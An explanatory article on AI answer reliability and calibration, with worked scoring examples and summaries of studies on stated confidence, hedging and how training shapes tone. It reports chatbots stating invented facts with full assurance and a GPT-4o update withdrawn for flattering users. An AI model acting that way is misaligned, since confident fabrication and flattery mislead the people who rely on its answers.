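# Telling reliable from unreliable AI answers when both sound equally confident

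## What makes an answer reliable, and what confidence measures

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Many people now look things up with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on these models. If a user asks for the capital of France, the chatbot gives a short, plain answer, "Paris". It often replies in the same way when a user asks for an obscure person's birthday, giving a day and a month, but the date may be made up.

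*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from May 2025. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew one. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. These answers look no different from the date a model gives for Einstein's birthday, which large models seldom get wrong because it appears so often in their training text.

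A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, but they are still just as hard for readers to recognize.

A single answer, such as "Paris", can be right or wrong, but reliability applies only to a class of answers. It is the share of correct answers that a given model gives to a defined kind of question under defined conditions. A newer model may have a different share, and so may the same model with a search engine attached. A random guess at a birthday will be correct about once in 365 tries, but a correct guess doesn't make the guessing more reliable. A reliable domain is a class of questions on which the share is high enough for the intended use. For example, 95% might be enough for a pub quiz but far too low for drug doses.

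Surface confidence is how sure an answer sounds or claims to be, based on its tone, hedging words or a stated percentage. Readers want to know whether the answer is correct, but they usually see only its surface confidence. Knowing how reliable that class of answers is would help, but the screen doesn't show it.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

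P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

For the capital of France, the program puts nearly all of the probability on some way of writing "Paris", but for an obscure person's birthday it may spread the probability across hundreds of dates. It still picks one date, and the answer doesn't show how widely the probability was spread.

Developers make such a model in two stages. In pretraining, they repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns higher probability to the text of a very large corpus. This produces a text predictor, which will continue a recipe or a forum argument as readily as it answers a question. In post-training, they turn the predictor into an assistant by training it on example conversations and by using reinforcement learning, which makes replies more likely when people or automatic graders score them well. OpenAI's *GPT-4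 Technical Report* (2023) describes training GPT-4 to predict the next token, then post-training it, which improved its measured factuality.

### Two senses of "calibrated"

The word "calibrated" comes from forecasting. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, trace it to a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, who used the example of a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announces a 30% chance of rain, and if her other percentages match how often it rains in the same way.

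A model's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given at 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Like reliability, calibration is a property of a set of answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its reported confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

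Researchers also call a model calibrated when its probabilities for text match the frequencies in its training data. This kind of calibration describes next-word prediction and doesn't directly measure truth. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a made-up sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A good predictor should rate "sandwich" as a likely word after "tuna", since people often write such sentences. But if the same predictor generates sentences of this kind on its own, nearly all of them will be false.

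Suppose the training text holds no clue to a person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are about as well calibrated as they could be, but the program picks one date at random and prints it, and that date is wrong 364 times out of 365. If the model added "with a confidence of 0.3%", its stated confidence would be calibrated too. Without that remark, the reader gets a flat assertion. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it writes.

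The two senses of confidence come close together on a multiple-choice question, where the whole answer is a single token, A, B, C or D, and the probability of that token can serve directly as confidence in the answer. In free text, a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of its confidence in the fact. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead drew many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but models that had also had instruction training were not reliably so. Even the well-calibrated confidence came from repeated sampling,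 so someone reading a single reply doesn't have it.

A claim that a model "is calibrated" means little unless the reader knows which measure of confidence it refers to. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour such as hedging are not interchangeable, and that a model may do well on one and badly on another. Studies even disagree about which is the better guide. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

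### Scoring stated confidence

Readers also need to know whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and calibration doesn't measure it. Three scores are in common use, and each measures something different. Each requires only a confidence between 0 and 1 for every answer and a judgment of whether the answer was correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The analyst sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, takes the difference between mean confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the differences, weighting each group by its size:

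ECE = Σ (group size / total) × | share correct in group − mean confidence in group |

A score of zero is perfect. The score depends somewhat on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify this choice.

The Brier score is the mean, over all answers, of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores 0.98, and one given with 50% confidence scores 0.25. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports the Brier score alongside ECE because it penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination, while ECE measures only calibration.

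AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, adding ten points to every confidence percentage doesn't change it.

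### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 490 of 500 geography questions right (98%) and 310 of 500 questions about the lives of minor historical figures right (62%). Overall, it gets 800 right and 200 wrong, and 190 of the wrong answers are about the historical figures.

If the model instead states "80%" after every answer, all 1,000 answers fall into one group. The mean confidence and the share correct are both 80%, so the ECE is zero. For the Brier score, each of the 800 correct answers adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the 200 wrong ones adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 32 + 128 = 160, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.16. Every pair of a correct and a wrong answer is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

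If the model's stated confidence is instead 98% in geography and 62% in biography, with the answers unchanged, ECE is again zero. The average squared error per answer is 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.0196 in geography and, by the same calculation, 0.2356 in biography. The mean of the two is a Brier score of about 0.128. For AUROC, there are 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 490 × 190 = 93,100 of them, and 63,800 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 125,000 out of 160,000, or an AUROC of about 0.78.

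Two overconfident versions of the same model are worth setting beside these.

| What the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for everything | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 98% in geography, 62% in biography | 0 | 0.128 | 0.78 |
| 95% for everything | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.50 |
| 99% in geography, 89% in biography | 0.14 | 0.164 | 0.78 |

ECE is perfect both for the model whose confidence never separates its strong subject from its weak one and for the model whose confidence always does. The model in the bottom row ranks its answers as well as the best one in the table, and a reader who had learned to distrust its answers with confidence below 95% would do well. But its Brier score is slightly worse than that of the model with 80% confidence in every answer, because its 89% confidence in biography is so far above its accuracy there.

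The improvement from 0.160 to 0.128 comes from resolution, one component of the Brier score. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the overall share correct. (Murphy called calibration error "reliability", a different sense from the one above.) Here the uncertainty term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Both domains lie 18 points from 80%, so resolution is 0.18² = 0.0324 for the model that gives each domain its own figure, and its score is 0.16 − 0.0324 = 0.1276. A constant 80% has zero resolution and scores 0.16.

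Real models show the same pattern in milder form. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small Qwen2.5 models on trivia and mathematics. They compared the confidence the models stated in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement (0.033 against 0.068), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was good because it stayed near the overall success rate. It was still somewhat informative, since a constant 28% would have had a Brier score of about 0.20. These models have at most 7 billion parameters and belong to an old family, so the figures can't be used to predict how the largest current systems would perform.

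Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, report a result even closer to the geography and biography case. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated percentages and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems, Math500 and the harder MinervaMath. Its success rate fell by 39.1% from Math500 to MinervaMath, while its mean stated confidence fell by only 9.7%.

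Readers can rarely look up such figures for the model they use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no measure of calibration. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

### What an even tone adds to an estimate

Most answers carry no percentage at all, only a tone. How much should an assured tone raise a reader's estimate that an answer is correct? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, settles it:

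odds of correct after hearing the tone = odds before × P(assured tone | correct) / P(assured tone | wrong)

The fraction at the end determines how much an assured tone changes the odds that an answer is correct. Of the same 1,000 answers, 800 are correct and 200 are wrong, so the odds are 4 to 1 before the reader considers tone. If 95% of the correct answers and 95% of the wrong ones sound assured, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Counting the answers gives the same result. Of the 950 that sound assured, 760 are correct and 190 are wrong, so 80% are correct, the same share as in the full 1,000.

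If only 60% of the wrong answers sounded assured, there would be 120 of them beside the 760 correct ones, and the estimated chance that an assured answer is correct should rise to 86%. An assured tone can therefore be evidence of correctness, but only if it is rarer among wrong answers than among right ones, and the size of that difference determines how strong the evidence is. How assured an answer sounds in absolute terms is irrelevant. Blanket caution is equally uninformative, because a model that puts "I may be mistaken" in front of every reply attaches it to right and wrong answers alike. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count this as a calibration failure alongside confident error. People do not naturally reason this way, though, and the two researchers cite work finding that users adjust their trust to how confident a model appears.

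In this example, however, the subject of the question is strong evidence. Geography accounts for 490 of the 800 correct answers but only 10 of the 200 wrong ones. Dividing the first proportion by the second gives 0.6125 / 0.05 = 12.25, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into 49 to 1, or a 98% chance that the answer is correct. For biography, the same calculation lowers the estimate to 62%. Real questions do not come with a known domain and success rate, and it is hard to choose which class of past answers to compare a new one with.

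Tone can also seem to predict accuracy only because it varies with the subject. Suppose the model sounds assured in all of its geography answers and half of its biography answers, and that within biography the tone has no connection with being right. Across both subjects, 645 of the 750 assured answers are correct, or 86%, so the tone looks informative. Within biography, 155 of the 250 assured answers are correct, or 62%, the same rate as for biography answers overall. A reader who can already see that the question is about a minor historical figure therefore learns nothing more from the tone.

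## What the wording of a single answer tells a reader

Tone is hard to score, so researchers usually ask a model to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage, then compare the percentages for right and wrong answers. Any user can get such a percentage by asking for it along with the question.

### Percentages on right and wrong answers

Early results were discouraging. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five medical specialties, made up of 655 licensing-exam questions and two rewordings of each. The models had to divide 100% among the four options. On average they stated 76.1% confidence when right and 74.4% when wrong. Averaging the rows of the study's table gives 74.4% and 72.8%, which is about the same gap.

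Stated confidence depended far more on the model than on whether the answer was right. GPT-3.5 averaged 82% confidence and got 49% of the questions right, while GPT-4o averaged 63% and got 74% right. Even for GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which had the widest gaps, confidence was only five or six points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and each model's ratings varied much more than that from one answer to the next. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. All of these models are now old, so the study is better evidence about past models than about current ones.

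ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote the questions by hand and kept them private, so that they could not turn up in training data. There are 50 of each of four kinds:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table
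- calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a given Harry Potter chapter
- unknowable facts, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026

Each model gave a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, and the prompt defined 25 as a random guess. The researchers ran each model through the set three times. They scored a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that decline the hard questions look better than they are.

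Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Someone who guessed at random and gave 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse.

For models that get most of the questions right, a random guesser is a less useful baseline than a model with the same accuracy that always gives that accuracy as its confidence. Such a model has no resolution, so its Brier score is the share correct times the share wrong. The last two columns below show this comparison using the benchmark's published figures.

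| | Share correct | Brier score | Score if confidence never varied | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

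The two leaders, Gemini and Opus, tie on the Brier score, but Gemini's score comes more from correct answers and Opus's more from the confidence percentages it gave. Opus 4.1 did worse than the random guesser, yet its confidence was still mildly informative about whether it was right. Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and these numbers had little to do with whether it was right. It was also one of the more recent models in the test, so newer models are not always better at judging when they are wrong.

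The human row warrants some caution. It describes one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's scores on the four kinds of question average 66%, which doesn't match the overall score of 70.5%. With either figure, the volunteer's confidence improved the score more than any model's did.

The best recent models can give informative percentages, a clear advance on the clinical study, but readers could supply some of that information themselves. Nearly all the models did well at the calculations. On the unknowable questions they tended to state 25%, which was too low, since they guessed right far more often than that. Anyone can see that a model can't know the answer to a question about a kiosk in Madrid. A benchmark that mixes easy and impossible questions gives a model credit for telling the two apart, just as the model in the earlier worked example gained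 by giving geography and biography different percentages. It is harder to separate right answers from wrong ones when the questions look alike.

Models can also give high confidence ratings to answers that contain dangerous mistakes. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, had three models answer simulated patients' questions about 200 radiology reports and rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. Among 131 answers containing clinically significant misinformation, the share rated 8 or higher was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 100% for Grok.

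These shares are only the denominator of the fraction in Bayes' rule. The numerator is the share of accurate answers with ratings that high. Since the numerator can't exceed 100%, the fraction can be at most 1 for Grok, so a rating of 8 or more gave no reason to think its answer was free of serious error. The maximum is about 1.07 for GPT-4o mini, which is hardly better, and about 1.6 for Claude, so a high rating from Claude might have been some evidence of accuracy.

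### What else a percentage reflects

If a model's percentage estimated the chance that an answer is right, it should drop sharply when a wrong answer replaces the right one. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a question and an answer they had chosen, and the model wrote only the probability that the answer was right. In an invented example, the question is which river flows through Vienna, and the right answer is the Danube. The wrong answer would be one that another model had actually given, such as the Rhine. If no other model had erred, they used the right answer to a different question, such as Marie Curie.

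The models gave answers like the Marie Curie one about 18% confidence on average, so the percentages are lower for nonsense. But the right answer received only 5.6 percentage points more than the plausible wrong one. It had a higher percentage in 32% of pairs, the same percentage in 46% and a lower one in 22%. Counting ties as half, the right answer was rated higher in 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

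The same models did better when they rated their own answers to many different questions, with an average AUROC of 0.70. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that a model's stated percentage may be higher on easy questions than on hard ones while barely depending on which answer to a question is true.

In one comparison, the form of an answer affected the models' stated confidence more than its correctness did. On a set of trivia questions that lists several accepted forms of each answer, the models gave the standard form 15 points more confidence than an equally correct alternative. The standard form is usually the one the models would have written. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave almost the same confidence to its own answer as to the correct one. These results are consistent with stated confidence tracking plausibility, meaning how closely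 an answer resembles what the model would produce, but Kim and Kang claim only that stated confidence weakly separates right answers from wrong ones.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) proposes instead that a stated percentage reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer, and tests this in two stages. In the first, the model answers a question and then rates its confidence in a separate step, with no hint of the second stage. In the second, a new prompt shows the model its answer and lets it either commit, so that a fictitious user will receive the answer, or abstain, so that the user will receive "I don't know". Each confidence rating can then serve as a prediction of whether the answer was correct and of whether the model later committed to it.

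Kumaran ran this on eight models. Four answered directly, and on two sets of multiple-choice questions their stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68. The other four were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Across all combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Kumaran also measured confidence from the probability of the answer token, rescaled on separate questions, and found no such gap with that measure.

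Kumaran himself explains that the gap alone doesn't prove his point. The gap would also appear if the percentages were only rough estimates of correctness and the model abstained whenever its percentage fell below 60. The percentages would then predict abstention perfectly, but they would predict correctness only moderately well, since some answers rated 90% would be wrong.

To rule this out, he removed the part of the four direct-answer models' ratings that token probability could explain. If stated confidence were just a noisier version of the same evidence, the remainder would predict nothing. It still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result. In four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even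 when the token-based measure was also used, and the two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4.

The argument depends on token probability capturing nearly all the evidence about correctness. That is reasonable for models that answer directly, where token probability was Kumaran's best predictor of correctness, but doubtful for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text. In reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven cases Kumaran could compare. The gap between commitment and correctness appeared in these models too, but its explanation is less certain.

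A model's commitment to an answer is still weak evidence that the answer is right, because every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Sometimes this signal disappears. On one set of hard exam questions, Gemma 4 31B stated 100% confidence for more than 98% of its answers.

### The same percentage in different subjects

A model's stated confidence can be more reliable in one subject than in another, so a reader who has learned how far to trust "90% sure" in one subject can be misled in the next. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 multiple-choice questions from each of 20 medical specialties and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Averaged over the models, expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence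 and accuracy, ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The error in preventive medicine was mostly overconfidence, so the ratings there were perhaps 14 points too high.

Calibration also differed between models. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy of the six, at 90.4%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.060. Readers therefore can't treat a stated confidence of 90% as equivalent across models.

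The threefold range between subjects is probably a little exaggerated. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 90%, chance alone moves a model's score by about three points either way, which is not far below the error measured for skin. Boie and colleagues also did not control for the difficulty or style of the questions, and they note that answers in preventive medicine may be more open to dispute. Mistakes in the answer key would look the same as overconfidence. Still, the models were least accurate in preventive medicine, so the direction of the difference fits the mathematics results described earlier, in which confidence fell much less than accuracy on the harder set.

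This experiment used numbers, so applying it to words requires a further inference. "Probably" doesn't specify a probability, so a reader has to learn from experience how often answers with that word are correct. If a model uses the word as freely in preventive medicine as in dermatology but is right less often in preventive medicine, the word will mean something different in each field, and a reader won't be able to tell from the sentence itself.

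### People have the same trouble

People are also poor judges of their own accuracy, so it may be fair to judge models less harshly here. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) cite decades of research that finds human overconfidence in most domains. They gave chatbots and people the same tasks in five studies. The first covered ten weeks of the 2023–24 National Football League season, with about 50 people each week and 502 in total. Participants predicted the winner of every game that week, then estimated how many of their predictions would be right. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard did the same once a week.

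People's estimates of their share of correct predictions were off by an average of 15.7 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for ChatGPT and 11.2 for Bard. Only ChatGPT's lead over people was statistically significant. By this measure, the chatbots judged their own performance at least as well as people did.

But ChatGPT achieved this result by hardly changing its estimate from week to week. It expected to get about 67% of games right, with a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, and it got 66% right overall. People's estimates had a standard deviation of 17 points. A week has only about 14 games, so even a forecaster with a true success rate of 66% who always estimates 66% will miss the weekly result by around ten points by chance, and ChatGPT did about as well as that forecaster would.

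This is good calibration, and a reminder that "overconfident" doesn't mean "worse than a person would be". But a steady estimate near the average, like the constant 80% in the worked example, doesn't indicate which predictions will fail.

### How well readers judge an answer

Most readers never ask for a percentage, but form an impression from the answer and any explanation that comes with it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared that impression with the model's internal probability. Their 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited online. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

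For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probability the model gave to its chosen letter as its confidence. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true". The model then wrote an explanation. In the first experiment, 122 participants each read the explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They could not see the internal probability, and they mostly lacked the knowledge to answer the questions unaided.

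| Model and task | AUROC of internal probability | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only a little better than chance, so the model's computation held information about correctness that the ordinary explanations failed to pass on.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. With GPT-3.5, their AUROC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest. When participants then had to choose an answer themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time.

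These models are old, and the researchers picked questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so the figures come from harder conditions than everyday use. A reader who knows something about the subject, or who can look things up, might also do better. The experiment shows that the wording alone was of little help to readers who had little else to go on.

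Readers respond to wording, sometimes to features that have no connection to truth. In a second experiment, with the other 179 participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. Long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, left out the reasoning and gave only the answer and a remark on how sure the model was. People thought an answer was more likely to be right when the text was longer, but the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

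Fluent wording also seems to sway readers. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a page of research news, reports an experiment in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. If the chatbots differed in no other way, eloquence made up for the errors in users' ratings.

### Whether hedges help

Steyvers and his colleagues varied hedging in this second experiment. Explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal probability. Participants' estimates rose with each step up in stated certainty, and the statistical evidence for this was very strong for all three models.

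But hedges added this way lower trust in right answers as well as wrong ones. Like a confident tone, hedges are informative only if they appear more often on right answers than on wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 answers in the earlier example carry a hedge. If the hedges appear at random, about 80% of the hedged answers are correct, like the rest. If they appear on 180 right answers and 120 wrong ones, 60% of the hedged answers are correct, compared with about 89% of the other 700, which helps a reader decide which answers to check.

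Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of well-placed hedges by reanalyzing the responses from the second experiment. They kept only those whose wording matched the model's internal probability, with "I am not sure" on low-probability answers and "I am sure" on high ones. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations, and they separated right from wrong answers better for all three models. This is encouraging, but it is a simulation. No participant used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently informative, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on such hedges or ignore them. The improvement also came from a signal that the researchers read from the model's probabilities and put into words, which a model that hedges out of habit would not provide.

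At the other extreme, a standing disclaimer applies equally to every answer. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, tested one with 508 people, who read a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A notice about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information.

More specific expressions of doubt can change users' behaviour. Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by S. S. Y. Kim and others in which communicating uncertainty reduced users' overreliance on a model's answers. The benefit of accepting fewer wrong answers depends on how many right answers people also start to reject.

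In the simulation with matched hedges, participants were better at recognising which of the model's answers were doubtful, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

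## How training produces an even tone, and how training can change it

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named an investment fund that trades in New York. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it was guessing or asked where the user had seen the letters.

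Chatbots sound equally confident in reliable and unreliable answers partly because of the text they learn from, and partly because of what developers reward afterwards and how they measure performance.

### Imitating assured text

Pretraining adjusts a model to predict what people wrote, and people mostly write down what they know or think they know. An obituary states a date of birth without hedging, and an encyclopedia writer who can't find the date usually leaves it out. A date therefore nearly always follows the words "She was born on", and a model trained on thousands of such sentences will give a high probability to some date, even if the text never included that woman's birthday.

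The form of the sentence follows a pattern, but the date doesn't. In a September 2025 summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues draw the same contrast between spelling and brackets, which follow consistent rules, and a pet's birthday, which doesn't. Mistakes in spelling and brackets disappear as models grow, but a program trained on millions of pet photographs labelled with birthdays would still get new birthdays wrong. A pretrained model can therefore learn to sound like a well-informed writer on every subject, including those it has little information about.

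Cleaner training text alone would not fix this. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated next-word predictor will make some errors even if its training data has no falsehoods and includes plenty of examples of "I don't know". Their lower bound on the error rate depends on how many facts appear only once in the data.

### Training on human preferences

In one common form of post-training, people choose the better of two replies, over many pairs. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

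Suppose two replies give the same invented birthday, and one of them adds "I'm not certain of this". A rater who can't check the date can compare them only by tone. If raters choose the reply without the caveat more often, the reward model will score confident answers higher, and the assistant will drop the caveat from right and wrong answers alike. It is a plausible guess that raters have this preference, because the readers Steyvers and colleagues studied rated answers higher when the wording was more confident.

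*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites more direct evidence from a 2025 study by Leng and others. The study found that reward models often score confident replies higher, whether or not they are correct, and that this bias makes the assistants overconfident. Ratings can also change a chatbot's manner without anyone intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the company explained that it had given too much weight to immediate reactions such as thumbs-up clicks. The same kind of feedback could also produce false certainty, though that is a different fault.

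Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how post-training as a whole changes calibration. They gave multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects to the pretrained and finished assistant versions of six open models. They used the probability a model gave to each answer letter as its confidence. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. Putting the question into chat format added another 0.027 to the error. Over both steps, the error rose from 0.04 to 0.14 for Qwen3 30B and from 0.10 to 0.25 for Gemma 3 27B.

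These assistants had been through several kinds of training before release, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on human preferences. It does show that the damage comes mainly from the training and only a little from the chat format.

### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

The chat format also affects a model's confidence. A chat transcript labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this label alone changes how confident a model is. They gave the same six models a question and one possible answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one version the answer appeared in the assistant's message, as if the model had already given it, and in the other it appeared in the user's message. They repeated this for all four options of each question, so the model had not necessarily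 chosen the answer labeled as its own.

Confidence was higher under the assistant's label for all six models. The average difference was 18 percentage points when the models stated a percentage, and 27 points when they chose from a scale of phrases running from "very low" to "very high". It was 16 points when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the word "true". The difference in stated percentages was only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but 35 for Qwen3 30B.

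As a simple remedy, the researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's and then asking for a confidence rating. Anyone can do this by opening a new chat and asking how likely the answer is to be right. In the experiment, this reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

That improvement is less impressive than it looks, though, because three of the four options to every question are wrong. Lowering confidence in every option by the same amount would also improve the calibration of an overconfident model. Correcting that bias is useful, but a lower percentage on every answer wouldn't help a reader pick out the wrong ones.

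### Why guessing never scores worse than "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same zero as an error. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score from guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score from "I don't know" = 0

Guessing never does worse on average than admitting ignorance, because p can't be negative, and it does better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues show that such a guess always exists when one of a finite list of answers must be right, since the answers can't all have a probability of zero. Someone who guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers will score about one point, with no penalty for the wrong dates, while someone who admits to not knowing them will score none.

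Kalai and colleagues checked ten tests that are well known or appear on influential leaderboards, and nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" might earn a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors could earn a 5 or 6.

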